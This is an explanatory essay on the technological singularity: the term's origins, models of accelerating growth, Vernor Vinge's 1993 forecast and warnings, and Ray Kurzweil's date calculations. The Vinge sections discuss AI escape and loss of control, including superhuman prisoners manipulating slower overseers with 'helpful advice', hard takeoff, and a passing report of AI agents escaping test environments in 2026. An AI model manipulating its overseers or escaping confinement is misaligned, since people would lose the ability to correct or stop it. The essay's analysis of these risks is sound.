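# Whether the technological singularity is more feasible or more dangerous than expected

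## What a technological singularity is, and the two questions about it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition after which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress too fast for people to predict or direct. In most versions, the intelligence is artificial. Machines become better than people at research, including research on machines, and the pace of change no longer depends on human minds. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the result as a break in human history, after which people's fate depends largely on how they interact with artificial agents.

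In July 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, announced that the singularity had begun, though he also described it as one long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Whether he was right depends partly on what "singularity" means, and writers have used the word for quite different things.

### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of the computer, about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These, he wrote, seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

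Later writers credit the idea to von Neumann, probably correctly, but the evidence is weak. Ulam gave no date, used no quotation marks and did not say whether he or von Neumann chose the word. In a letter to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) admitted rushing the draft to meet a deadline. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function does not approach any value, not even infinity. That fits a breakdown of prediction better than growth towards infinity, though nobody can now tell whether either man meant the term so precisely.

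Ulam's sentence also does not mention intelligent machines. That part of the idea came from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that machines would design better machines, and from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits Vinge with introducing the term in its present sense in a 1983 opinion article. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) described the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect beyond that of present-day humans.

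### Three claims under one name

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and sorted the main ones into three groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had described much the same groups in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and gave each a modest and a strong form.

One claim is that progress keeps accelerating because technology helps people make more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The stronger claim is that this acceleration follows curves so smooth that forecasters can predict when inventions will arrive.

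Another is that the future becomes unpredictable. Human brains have produced all technology so far, and a world shaped by better minds would be stranger than one that only had better gadgets. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form of this claim by arguing that you can predict a chess computer's moves only if you play at its level, so nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do.

Most people now associate the word "singularity" with the claim of a runaway loop, in which intelligence produces technology that raises intelligence, which then produces better technology. In the strong form of the claim, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. This is usually called an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It would end in superintelligence,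 an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all cognitive work.

Yudkowsky argued that the modest forms of these claims support one another, while the strong forms tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is making a prediction that the unpredictability claim rules out. They are also assuming that smarter machines would not change the trend, which believers in the loop deny.

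Each of these claims can hold without the others. Sandberg reviews economic models in which a growing population invents more and the inventions support more people, so progress accelerates without machine intelligence. He also formalises a sketch by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays constant. Machines seem far less capable than people for a long time, then cross the narrow human range and keep improving. Superintelligence still takes people by surprise, even though progress is linear and involves no feedback loop. Unpredictability can arise in an ordinary market, because in some models of supply and demand small errors about today's prices grow until forecasts become worthless.

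Some thinkers accept only part of the singularity idea. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reduces careful accounts to acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and cites the physicist Eric Chaisson as accepting acceleration and superintelligence but seeing no special break in history. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, takes the runaway loop seriously but expects some general features of the society that follows to be predictable.

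The claim that progress accelerates and the claim that machines will improve themselves are not fully independent. A runaway loop of self-improvement implies that machine intelligence accelerates once the loop starts, but it implies nothing about the centuries before. As Sandberg points out, data on historical growth can therefore probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion. For example, a chart of accelerating output since 1800 is relevant to whether progress accelerates but provides very little evidence about whether machines will improve themselves.

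### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 10 years reaches 1,024 after a century and roughly 10³⁰ after a millennium. It becomes extremely large but is still finite on every date.

Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks as the quantity rises. If the first doubling takes 10 years and each later one takes half as long as the last, the next doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on. After every doubling, the time left until year 20 equals the time the doubling just took, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

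| Doublings completed | Size | Years elapsed, constant doubling time | Years elapsed, halving doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 50 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 20, less about a week |
| 20 | about 1 million | 200 | 20, less about ten minutes |

Sandberg covers both cases with a single equation, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the quantity (knowledge, say), X′ is its rate of growth, g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly the existing stock feeds further growth. When φ equals 1, growth is exponential. When φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When φ is even slightly above 1, X reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The halving example has φ = 2 and reaches infinity in year 20. If φ were 1.1 and the first doubling still took 10 years, the date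 would be about year 149. Any date predicted this way therefore depends heavily on an exponent that is hard to measure.

Chalmers describes a mechanism that would make doubling times halve, which he calls a speed explosion. Suppose that engineers need two years to double the speed of processors, and that human-level AI systems running on those processors take over the engineering. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Chalmers distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion, since a faster mind isn't necessarily a more intelligent one. Hutter adds that if the argument is valid, the steady historical trend in chip speed implies that the trend itself will break, by accelerating rather than by slowing down as people usually expect.

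No real system can follow the curve to its end. In the bottom row of the table, the twentieth doubling takes about ten minutes, and the next would take five. Growth would slow long before that, because someone has to make the chips, run the experiments and wait for the results. Even without these delays, energy, matter and the maximum speed of travel would limit growth. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time, which is too slow to sustain exponential growth in physical resources, let alone hyperbolic growth.

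Some economists therefore reject any model of knowledge with φ above 1. Sandberg thinks this goes too far. The equations of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists take them as marking where the theory stops applying, not as a reason to discard it everywhere else. A hyperbolic equation might fit well for decades until some factor it leaves out becomes dominant. Growth could then level off, continue more slowly or reverse, and the equation can't be used to predict which.

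So the objection that infinite growth is impossible rules out a singularity only in the strictest sense of the word. Chalmers accepts that physical law probably rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but he doubts that human thinking is anywhere near the physical limits. Growth could stop being hyperbolic early and still reach a level far above human ability.

### Compute, AI agents and AI research

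Compute is the hardware and processing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. It costs money, uses electricity and depends on factories that take years to build.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as code and the internet. A chatbot answers a question about a broken program, but an agent can open the program, change it, run the tests and try again, often without a person approving each step.

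AI research is the search for better designs, training methods and tests for AI systems. It takes compute as well as researchers' labour, because most ideas need an experiment. Recursive self-improvement, the present-day form of the runaway loop, is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides that loop into AI software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, since a new version needs only a new round of training, and machines will probably take it over first. Chip production has the longest delays because it requires new factories. Software could therefore improve quickly while hardware still limits the loop, and one of the main points in dispute is how much that limit matters.

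### Feasibility and danger as separate questions

Whether a singularity is "more feasible than expected" depends on whose expectation is used. Suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2035. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, so 2035 would be later than he forecast, though he has since disowned that prediction. But it would be earlier than Chalmers expected, since he wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

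Forecasters often predict a rate of progress or a mechanism as well as a date, and these need checking too, because the date can be right for the wrong reason. If machines reach a predicted level on schedule because companies spent far more on compute than anyone foresaw, that adds little support to the argument that machines would improve themselves.

A claim that the singularity is "more dangerous than expected" needs to specify a harm and an earlier estimate of it. The possible harms differ greatly. Chalmers mentions the end of the human race and an arms race of warring machines. Eden finds that serious accounts consider superintelligent AI dangerous because it would pursue its goal without regard for the people in the way, not because it would be malicious. One result could be loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.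 Misuse, in which people deliberately use an obedient system to do harm, is a different problem, and an incident of misuse is weak evidence about loss of control.

According to Ulam, von Neumann considered a new calamity extremely likely almost immediately after the Second World War. The calamity did not happen, which counts against his estimate but does not disprove it, since a likely disaster can fail to happen by luck. Forecasts of extinction are harder to test, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Evidence for or against them has to come from smaller events that the same reasoning predicts.

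Speed connects the two questions. In *Can we survive technology?*, an essay on nuclear weapons and other new technology, von Neumann (1955) feared that even minor inventions could decide a war before anyone could devise countermeasures. He thought earlier accelerations had done less harm because human reactions and habits set the pace of most processes, so faster technology had mainly let people operate over larger areas in the same time. By 1955 those operations were reaching the size of the earth, so further acceleration could no longer expand them.

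His reasoning shows how an earlier arrival can increase the danger, and under what conditions. If people need ten years to learn to supervise a new kind of machine, they will be ready if it arrives in twenty years but not if it arrives in five. But the early arrival does no harm if the machines speed up the safety work just as much, or if they turn out to be easy to supervise. An early date is therefore a reason to reassess the danger, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. Danger also doesn't require a singularity, since the weapons that worried von Neumann required no superhuman intelligence.

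One can think the transition needs managing without thinking it is bad. Von Neumann called technologies always constructive and beneficial, directly or indirectly, but warned that their consequences make the world less stable. He also doubted that people could suppress only the harmful ones, because technologies and sciences depend so closely on one another. Chalmers lists cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty as possible benefits, and the end of humanity as a possible harm. He concludes that even a small chance of a singularity makes it worth asking how to influence the outcome. If anything, larger benefits strengthen the case for care, since a disaster would forfeit them.

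People disagree about whether to hope for or fear the singularity partly because they use the word for two different things. Eden observes that writers who expect superintelligent software often describe a threat to human existence, while those who expect people to enhance their own minds usually describe an escape from disease and ageing. The popular press mixes up the two ideas.

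## Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast and warning

Vernor Vinge thought either superintelligent software or enhanced human minds could cause the singularity, and he saw danger in both. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In 1993 he predicted a range of dates for the singularity, listed signs that would precede it, and argued that nobody could stop it. These claims can now be judged against more than thirty years of events.

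### From a magazine column to a NASA symposium

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to a 2001 interview in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He reasoned that once machines matched human intelligence, the creative drive behind progress would no longer come from people, so the results would be in some sense unknowable. In a short column for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. Novelists who set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, already needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

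Ten years later, Vinge forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote the essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

Vinge explains this acceleration by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. People can run the test in their heads, which for many problems is thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again. Part of that progress would be I. J. Good's loop of machines that build better machines, which Vinge expected to run on ever shorter time scales.

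Superhuman intelligence was essential to Vinge's definition of the singularity. He thought von Neumann had been describing ordinary progress, which alone would produce more technical riches than people could absorb. Vinge did not expect anything to become infinite. In his replies to commenters in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, organized by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), he agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity".

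### Four routes and one hardware trend

Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

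He took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, and Vinge (2010) still called the breadth of such projects one of the strongest arguments for a singularity. But he acknowledged that the first three routes all depend on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would have blocked all three. They also need software that can take advantage of the hardware, and by 1998 he considered software the most likely obstacle.

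Vinge based his dates largely on the hardware trend, which had been very steady for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To keep his deadline from shifting as time passed, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Predicting a date from hardware trends requires knowing how much hardware a mind needs, and in 1993 the estimates differed by a factor of ten million. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could make the gap a factor of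 ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing a gap of a thousand takes about 15 years, until 2007, and closing a gap of ten billion takes about 50, until 2042.

Vinge also expected software to lag behind hardware. He thought writing it would involve many false starts, so intelligent machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This is in tension with his 2030 limit. If hardware caught up near the end of Moravec's range and the software took another decade, the singularity would come in the 2040s, and his argument gives no reason to think that unlikely.

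### The signs he expected

Vinge expected the difficulty that science fiction writers had met to spread to other creative work. He predicted that machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs and leave productive work to an ever smaller elite, finally fulfilling the old predictions of true technological unemployment. Radical ideas would also become commonplace faster. He felt that ideas had taken decades to reach the wider culture when he began writing but now took about eighteen months, though he joked that his own imagination might be failing. He thought the singularity would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who caused it.

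In 1998 Vinge added a sign that is easier to check. He would bet against a singularity if programmers kept treating software as deterministic engineering. He thought a singularity was likely if they began to get results from very powerful hardware using non-deterministic methods that resembled biology. In that case, animal terms might be the best way to describe the most powerful systems within ten or fifteen years. He also proposed watching for persistent unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving between sectors, and for leading research groups that no longer ran short of scientists and engineers.

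Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity did not occur. In 1993 he wrote that hardware progress would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work it required. In 1998 he offered a half-serious rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. If each doubling of hardware power adds the same fixed amount of effectiveness, exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in what computers can do. Vinge didn't claim that the rule was true, but it shows how hardware could keep improving without leading to a singularity.

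### Why he thought it dangerous

The case for danger begins with competition. In *Technological Singularity*, slightly changed for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) argued that every advance in automation brings a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He concluded that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

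Vinge thought it impractical to confine superhuman machines and safely use their results, as the engineer Eric Drexler had argued people could do. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own homes by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of their own time, the prisoners could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoners would last about 32 seconds for the masters, who would have no time to check the advice as it arrived.

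The thought experiment assumes that the masters act on what the prisoner tells them and that the prisoner wants to leave. The first assumption is reasonable, since a machine has no value if nobody uses its output. The second needs an argument about what the machine would want, and Vinge offered only the remark that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. His million-fold speed advantage is also an extreme case. The AI agents that got out of test environments in 2026 had nothing close to it, so confinement can fail without that advantage.

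Another possibility is to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous version. This is an empirical claim, and it doesn't hold for every rule. A customer may pay more for a machine that reliably does what it is told, in which case competition favours the machine with rules. His argument applies best to rules that stop a machine from doing something profitable or militarily useful.

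Both arguments work even for what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity would be a different kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow. If he was right, people can't work out a superintelligent machine's plans by imagining a person who thinks very fast.

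Hanson objected that a mind with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels in a general way, if slowly. Vinge had no decisive answer and admitted that he had come to find this level-headed view more plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but have extraordinarily good intuition because of what goes on beneath it. This concession does not undermine his 1993 warning, because understanding a rival in general terms does not give anyone the power to stop it.

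Vinge considered the physical extinction of the human race possible, but thought that what minds might be made to endure could be more frightening. He pointed to the different ways people treat animals. In a world run by superhuman minds, minds of roughly human ability would still be useful as components in devices or in the lower functions of larger minds. Some might only process signals. Others might be very human-like, but with a single-minded dedication that people in 1993 would have treated as mental illness. These minds could be the closest thing left to human beings.

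Vinge gave more weight to the speed of the transition in his later work. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff but very few in a hard one, which he thought would be more like a natural disaster than a social change. In a 2008 essay quoted by Gizmodo, he argued that a hard takeoff was possible because malicious software such as the Slammer worm had already spread extremely fast, and because early humans could change the world orders of magnitude faster than other animals.

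Vinge thought a hard takeoff during an arms race might be an extinction event. In the scenario he sketched in 1998, two states each believe that the first to build a superintelligence will win permanently. They spy on each other with ever better technology, and as the race comes down to its final hours, both take enormous risks.

### Does competition make it inevitable?

Vinge claimed that if the singularity can happen, it will. He allowed that machine intelligence might be impossible or need far more hardware than people expected. But even if machine intelligence is possible, competition does not always lead to a race.

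Suppose that two countries can each build a superhuman machine or hold back. If only one builds, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build, neither gains an advantage. If at least one builds, there is a probability p of a disaster in which each loses 100. When its rival builds, a country faces that risk anyway, so it does better to build and avoid losing 10. When its rival holds back, building gains it 10 but adds an expected loss of 100p, so building is better only if p is below 10 per cent. At a higher p, each country prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Both a race and mutual restraint are then stable, and which one occurs depends on trust and on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

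Vinge's argument has two good defences. First, competitors may disagree about the risk, p, and a government that puts it at 1 per cent will build even if its rival would have held back. Second, the path to superintelligence involves many decisions. Vinge wrote of the advantage of every advance in automation, and each advance may be profitable while adding only a little risk, so competitors could reach the dangerous point without ever choosing it. This version of the argument is more convincing than the claim that governments in deadly fear would carry on regardless.

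The argument also depends on how many people could be the "someone else" who gets there first. If a superhuman machine needs enormous data centres and specialised chips, as the leading AI systems do now, only a few organisations can attempt to build one, and governments can find them. But no agreement among governments could stop everyone if an ordinary computer were enough. An agreement would also become harder to enforce if the cost of a given level of ability fell.

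Even a sound argument that the singularity is inevitable would not establish when it will happen. A twenty-year delay is compatible with everything Vinge wrote about competition, and it could be valuable to anyone hoping for a soft takeoff. In 2005 Vinge still thought there were very good arguments against banning research, but he had earlier urged caution about this kind of conclusion. When Yudkowsky told him in the 1998 discussion that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, Vinge felt the appeal but replied that many successful ideologies had paired those two claims, whether or not they were true. He added that the pairing is sometimes correct and that people must watch events as they unfold.

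### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge thought people could influence how the singularity turned out. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and argued that the people who set it off could choose initial conditions that made the result less hostile. He admitted that the right choice might not be clear.

Vinge's main candidate was intelligence amplification, the use of computers to make people more capable. He thought it was very likely a much easier route to superhuman ability than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in developing the human brain. Much of this work would not look like a singularity project. He proposed portable computer interfaces, better tools for group work, chess tournaments open to human-computer teams, and the use of such teams for art and hard mathematical searches. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest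 and might lead to the singularity before anything else.

Vinge also considered direct connections to the brain. A link of 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but would need extremely precise electrodes and detailed knowledge of how vision works. Adding such a link alongside the brain's existing paths would be harder still, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, in which the brain could grow around the connection.

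Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer, but he concluded only that it deserved consideration and might give people more options. Amplifying individuals could create what he called "a rather sinister elite". He argued that humans had evolved to be competitive over millions of years, whereas a mind engineers built from scratch might be more benign. He added that some people would find even a shared awakening of the Internet and all mankind a nightmare.

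By 2005 Vinge had a better argument for amplification. It might not slow the transition, but it could let researchers keep up with events, and networks could bring in large numbers of thoughtful people to give advice. To counter the danger of an elite, he wanted public research encouraged and its benefits spread widely, since nobody could ban secret military research. Amplification helps with oversight only if enough people become more capable before the machines do. In 2010 he warned that abrupt amplification would not be especially safe, because people are "naturally bloody-minded".

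### His alternatives in 2007

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, imagined a 2040 in which ageing enthusiasts in retirement homes ask where the singularity is. In this "Age of Failed Dreams", nobody learns to write the necessary software. Large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it, customers stop demanding better chips, and manufacturers slow down despite having reached no physical limit. Research on new materials then stagnates, partly because it lacks new generations of computers to support it.

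Such a world might not be safer. Vinge described three ways it could continue:

- In "A Return to MADness", countries go back to mutual assured destruction, the policy of deterring nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker, and the result is a civilisation-ending war.
- In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully and everyone reaches a high standard of living.
- In "The Wheel of Time", natural or man-made disasters repeatedly bring civilisation down and people rebuild it.

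Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. He also thought people were so worried about nuclear terrorism that they forgot how narrowly the world had escaped nuclear war between 1970 and 1990, when states might have used tens of thousands of nuclear weapons within days. He could think of no other threat in which human genius is so explicitly aimed at human destruction. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of the talk, his main concern was that humanity is running only one narrow experiment on Earth, and he considered self-sufficient settlements in space the best hope for long-term survival.

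Vinge still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future, which leaves open whether a catastrophe was more likely. He gave no probabilities, so it is unclear how much danger he thought a singularity would add. But he compared it with a world that still had nuclear weapons and environmental threats, so he could have feared the singularity without wanting progress to stop.

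### How the forecast stands in 2026

The AI route has advanced furthest. Machines now match or outperform experts at many intellectual tasks, using neural networks that run on hardware far more powerful than anything available in 1993. The route looks much more feasible than the sceptics Vinge answered that year expected. But the event he forecast has not happened, and nobody has shown that any system surpasses people in every intellectual and creative dimension, which was his standard in 2007.

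Vinge was right that the Internet would be powerful and influential, but so far he has been wrong that it might bring about the singularity before anything else did. This second forecast is hard to judge because, as Vinge (2008) acknowledged in *Signs of the Singularity*, this route would leave the most room to argue about whether the singularity had happened. Networks did contribute to AI in a way that his list of four routes does not capture, because people put an enormous amount of writing online and AI developers trained their systems on it.

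Vinge's modest predictions about interfaces have come true, but his radical ones have not. Most people can now reach a network from wherever they are, and brain implants have helped some paralysed people to communicate, but neither has made anyone superhumanly intelligent in the sense he meant. The mixed chess teams he proposed also came about, and for a time they could beat computers playing alone, but programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. His expectation that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building AI has therefore not held so far.

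Biological research has not produced a superhuman intellect either. Vinge still listed biology as a possible route in 2008, but by 2010 his main routes were AI, intelligence amplification, networks combined with people, and "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny connected sensors and processors. Connected devices have since spread widely, but they have not become anything like a mind.

The signs are also mixed:

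| Sign | Year he named it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over higher-level work | 1993 | Appeared, especially in programming and writing |
| True, persistent technological unemployment | 1993, 1998 | Not visible across whole economies |
| Radical ideas quickly become commonplace | 1993 | Plausible, but there is no agreed measure |
| Biological, non-deterministic software methods | 1998 | Appeared, with neural networks |
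| Leading research groups no longer lack skilled people | 1998 | Not yet, since AI companies still compete for researchers |
| Hardware progress levels off (a sign against) | 1993 | Clock speeds did, but total computing power kept growing |
| Demand for advanced hardware falls (a sign against) | 2007 | The opposite happened |

Vinge's most impressive forecast was about neural networks. He gave ten or fifteen years from 1998, and neural networks began to take over AI research in the early 2010s. Developers train these systems on examples instead of writing out every rule, which is close to what he described. Their success is evidence against the software barrier he feared most, but it doesn't prove that runaway self-improvement is coming, since a trained system can be very useful without being able to improve its successors much.

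Vinge's argument about danger is harder to evaluate. Companies compete intensely, as he expected, and confinement has failed in practice, but neither fact shows that a superhuman mind would escape or harm people. No one has tested his argument about strong superhumanity, because no such mind exists.

In 2008 Vinge, who died in 2024, stood by his date of 2030 as long as no catastrophe intervened, and in 2010 he told friends that the schedule still held. The essay's abstract said only that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, but in the essay he wrote that he believed the creation would occur in that time. That second forecast failed, because nobody had built a superhuman intelligence by 2023.

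Vinge's outer limit of 2030 has not passed, and he never said how surprised he would be if it passed without a singularity. A singularity in 2029 would fall within his wider range of dates but would not confirm his view that amplification was the easier route. If none has occurred by the end of 2030, that range will also have been wrong. This would be weaker evidence against the mechanism than against the dates, because the dates also depended on a guess about how much computing a mind requires and how long the software would take.

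## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge took his dates from a hardware trend and a rough guess at how much computing a mind requires. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same two quantities, but he put a number on each and had a theory of why the trend would continue. By 1990, when he published his first book of forecasts, he had built commercial speech recognition systems and a reading machine for blind people. His best-known dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines, so he mostly looks forward to the transition that Vinge feared.

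### How progress feeds on itself

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that an evolutionary process speeds up because each stage produces better methods, which the next stage uses. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, and early humans took millions. The first tools took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web spread in less than ten years. Engineers now use computers to design the next generation of computers.

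Any single method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, following an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil calls such a method a paradigm. He claims that a new paradigm takes over as the old one approaches its limit, so that a series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth.

Kurzweil's main example is computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The trend continued through five paradigms, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and Moore's Law describes only the last. He expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

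Kurzweil extended this to progress in general. He estimated that its rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A steady doubling every decade gives about 15,000, but he gets more because he thinks the doubling itself speeds up. He also predicted a century's worth of progress within 25 calendar years, by 2026, but there is no way to check this because nobody has defined a year of progress. Computation per dollar can be measured, so the testable part of his case depends on it.

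### From the mechanism to a formula

Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), which is ordinary exponential growth.

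That does not match his data, in which the doubling time shrinks. So he adds N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that it also grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge then grows at the rate dW/dt = c₂NV, or c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W. The solution is a double exponential, W = A·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], where A is a constant. The final formula in the 2001 essay is wrong, because it simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows faster than an ordinary exponential but more slowly than a double one. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, has the correct solution.

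Even a double exponential never reaches infinity. Its doubling time halves after a fixed number of years, whereas in the hyperbolic example from the first section it halved after every doubling. If a quantity doubles every year now and its doubling time halves every 40 years, the doubling time will be six months in 40 years and three months in 80, but it will never be zero. Kurzweil accepts this, and wrote in 2001 that growth rates remain finite and that there is no mathematical break, though there seems to be one to people with today's limited minds.

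The appendix also considers equations with a finite-time singularity, such as dW/dt = W². Kurzweil rejects them because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential fits the past data. He proposes a network effect, dW/dt = W + W ln W, as an alternative source of acceleration that also produces a double exponential. Compared with Sandberg's equation, this growth is faster than with φ = 1 but eventually slower than with any φ above 1.

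In the version with growing resources, the acceleration comes from spending that Kurzweil assumes will grow, so it is not self-sustaining. If that spending (N) levels off, the doubling time stops shrinking. His equations also leave out the number of researchers and treat each new piece of knowledge as no harder to find than the last, although chip progress has required a steeply rising research effort. In the network version, progress accelerates on its own, but this depends on an analogy between knowledge and the value of a network that Kurzweil doesn't test.

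### How he gets 2029 and 2045

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and 10¹⁹ for one that models every neuron in detail.

For the price of computation, he fitted a curve to the twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then:

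log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 2023, Kurzweil's formula gives 6 × 3.4^1.23 − 11 ≈ 16, so $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain. If the brain needs 10¹⁹, the date moves only to about 2031. Kurzweil therefore argued that even large errors in his brain estimate would shift the forecast by relatively few years. That is true if his curve is right, but if computation per dollar doubled only every two and a half years, a thousandfold error would shift the forecast by 25 years.

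Kurzweil's 2029 date requires software as well as hardware, and he expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument by a group that studies AI forecasting, he reasoned that the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of brain data were both doubling about every year, and that working models soon followed the data. But AI Impacts points out that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware. The 2029 date is therefore based much less on calculation than the 2023 date.

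The reconstruction of Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity starts with ten billion human brains, each performing 10¹⁶ calculations per second, for a total of 10²⁶. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computation. Each year's new machines would then provide about 10²⁶ calculations per second, matching all living human brains. He did not consider this profound enough to be the singularity. By the mid-2040s he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶, so the same trillion dollars would buy 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of the human race.

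Kurzweil's own price curve gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2045, which makes that year's new machines about 24 million times as powerful as humanity. The curve reaches 10²⁶, and so a billion times humanity's power, in 2049. The four-year difference hardly matters in a forecast like this, but the choice of a billion as the threshold does. As AI Impacts observes, a billionfold excess might mark the latest point by which something disruptive should have happened, but nothing in the argument explains why the much smaller excess of the 2030s would not already be disruptive.

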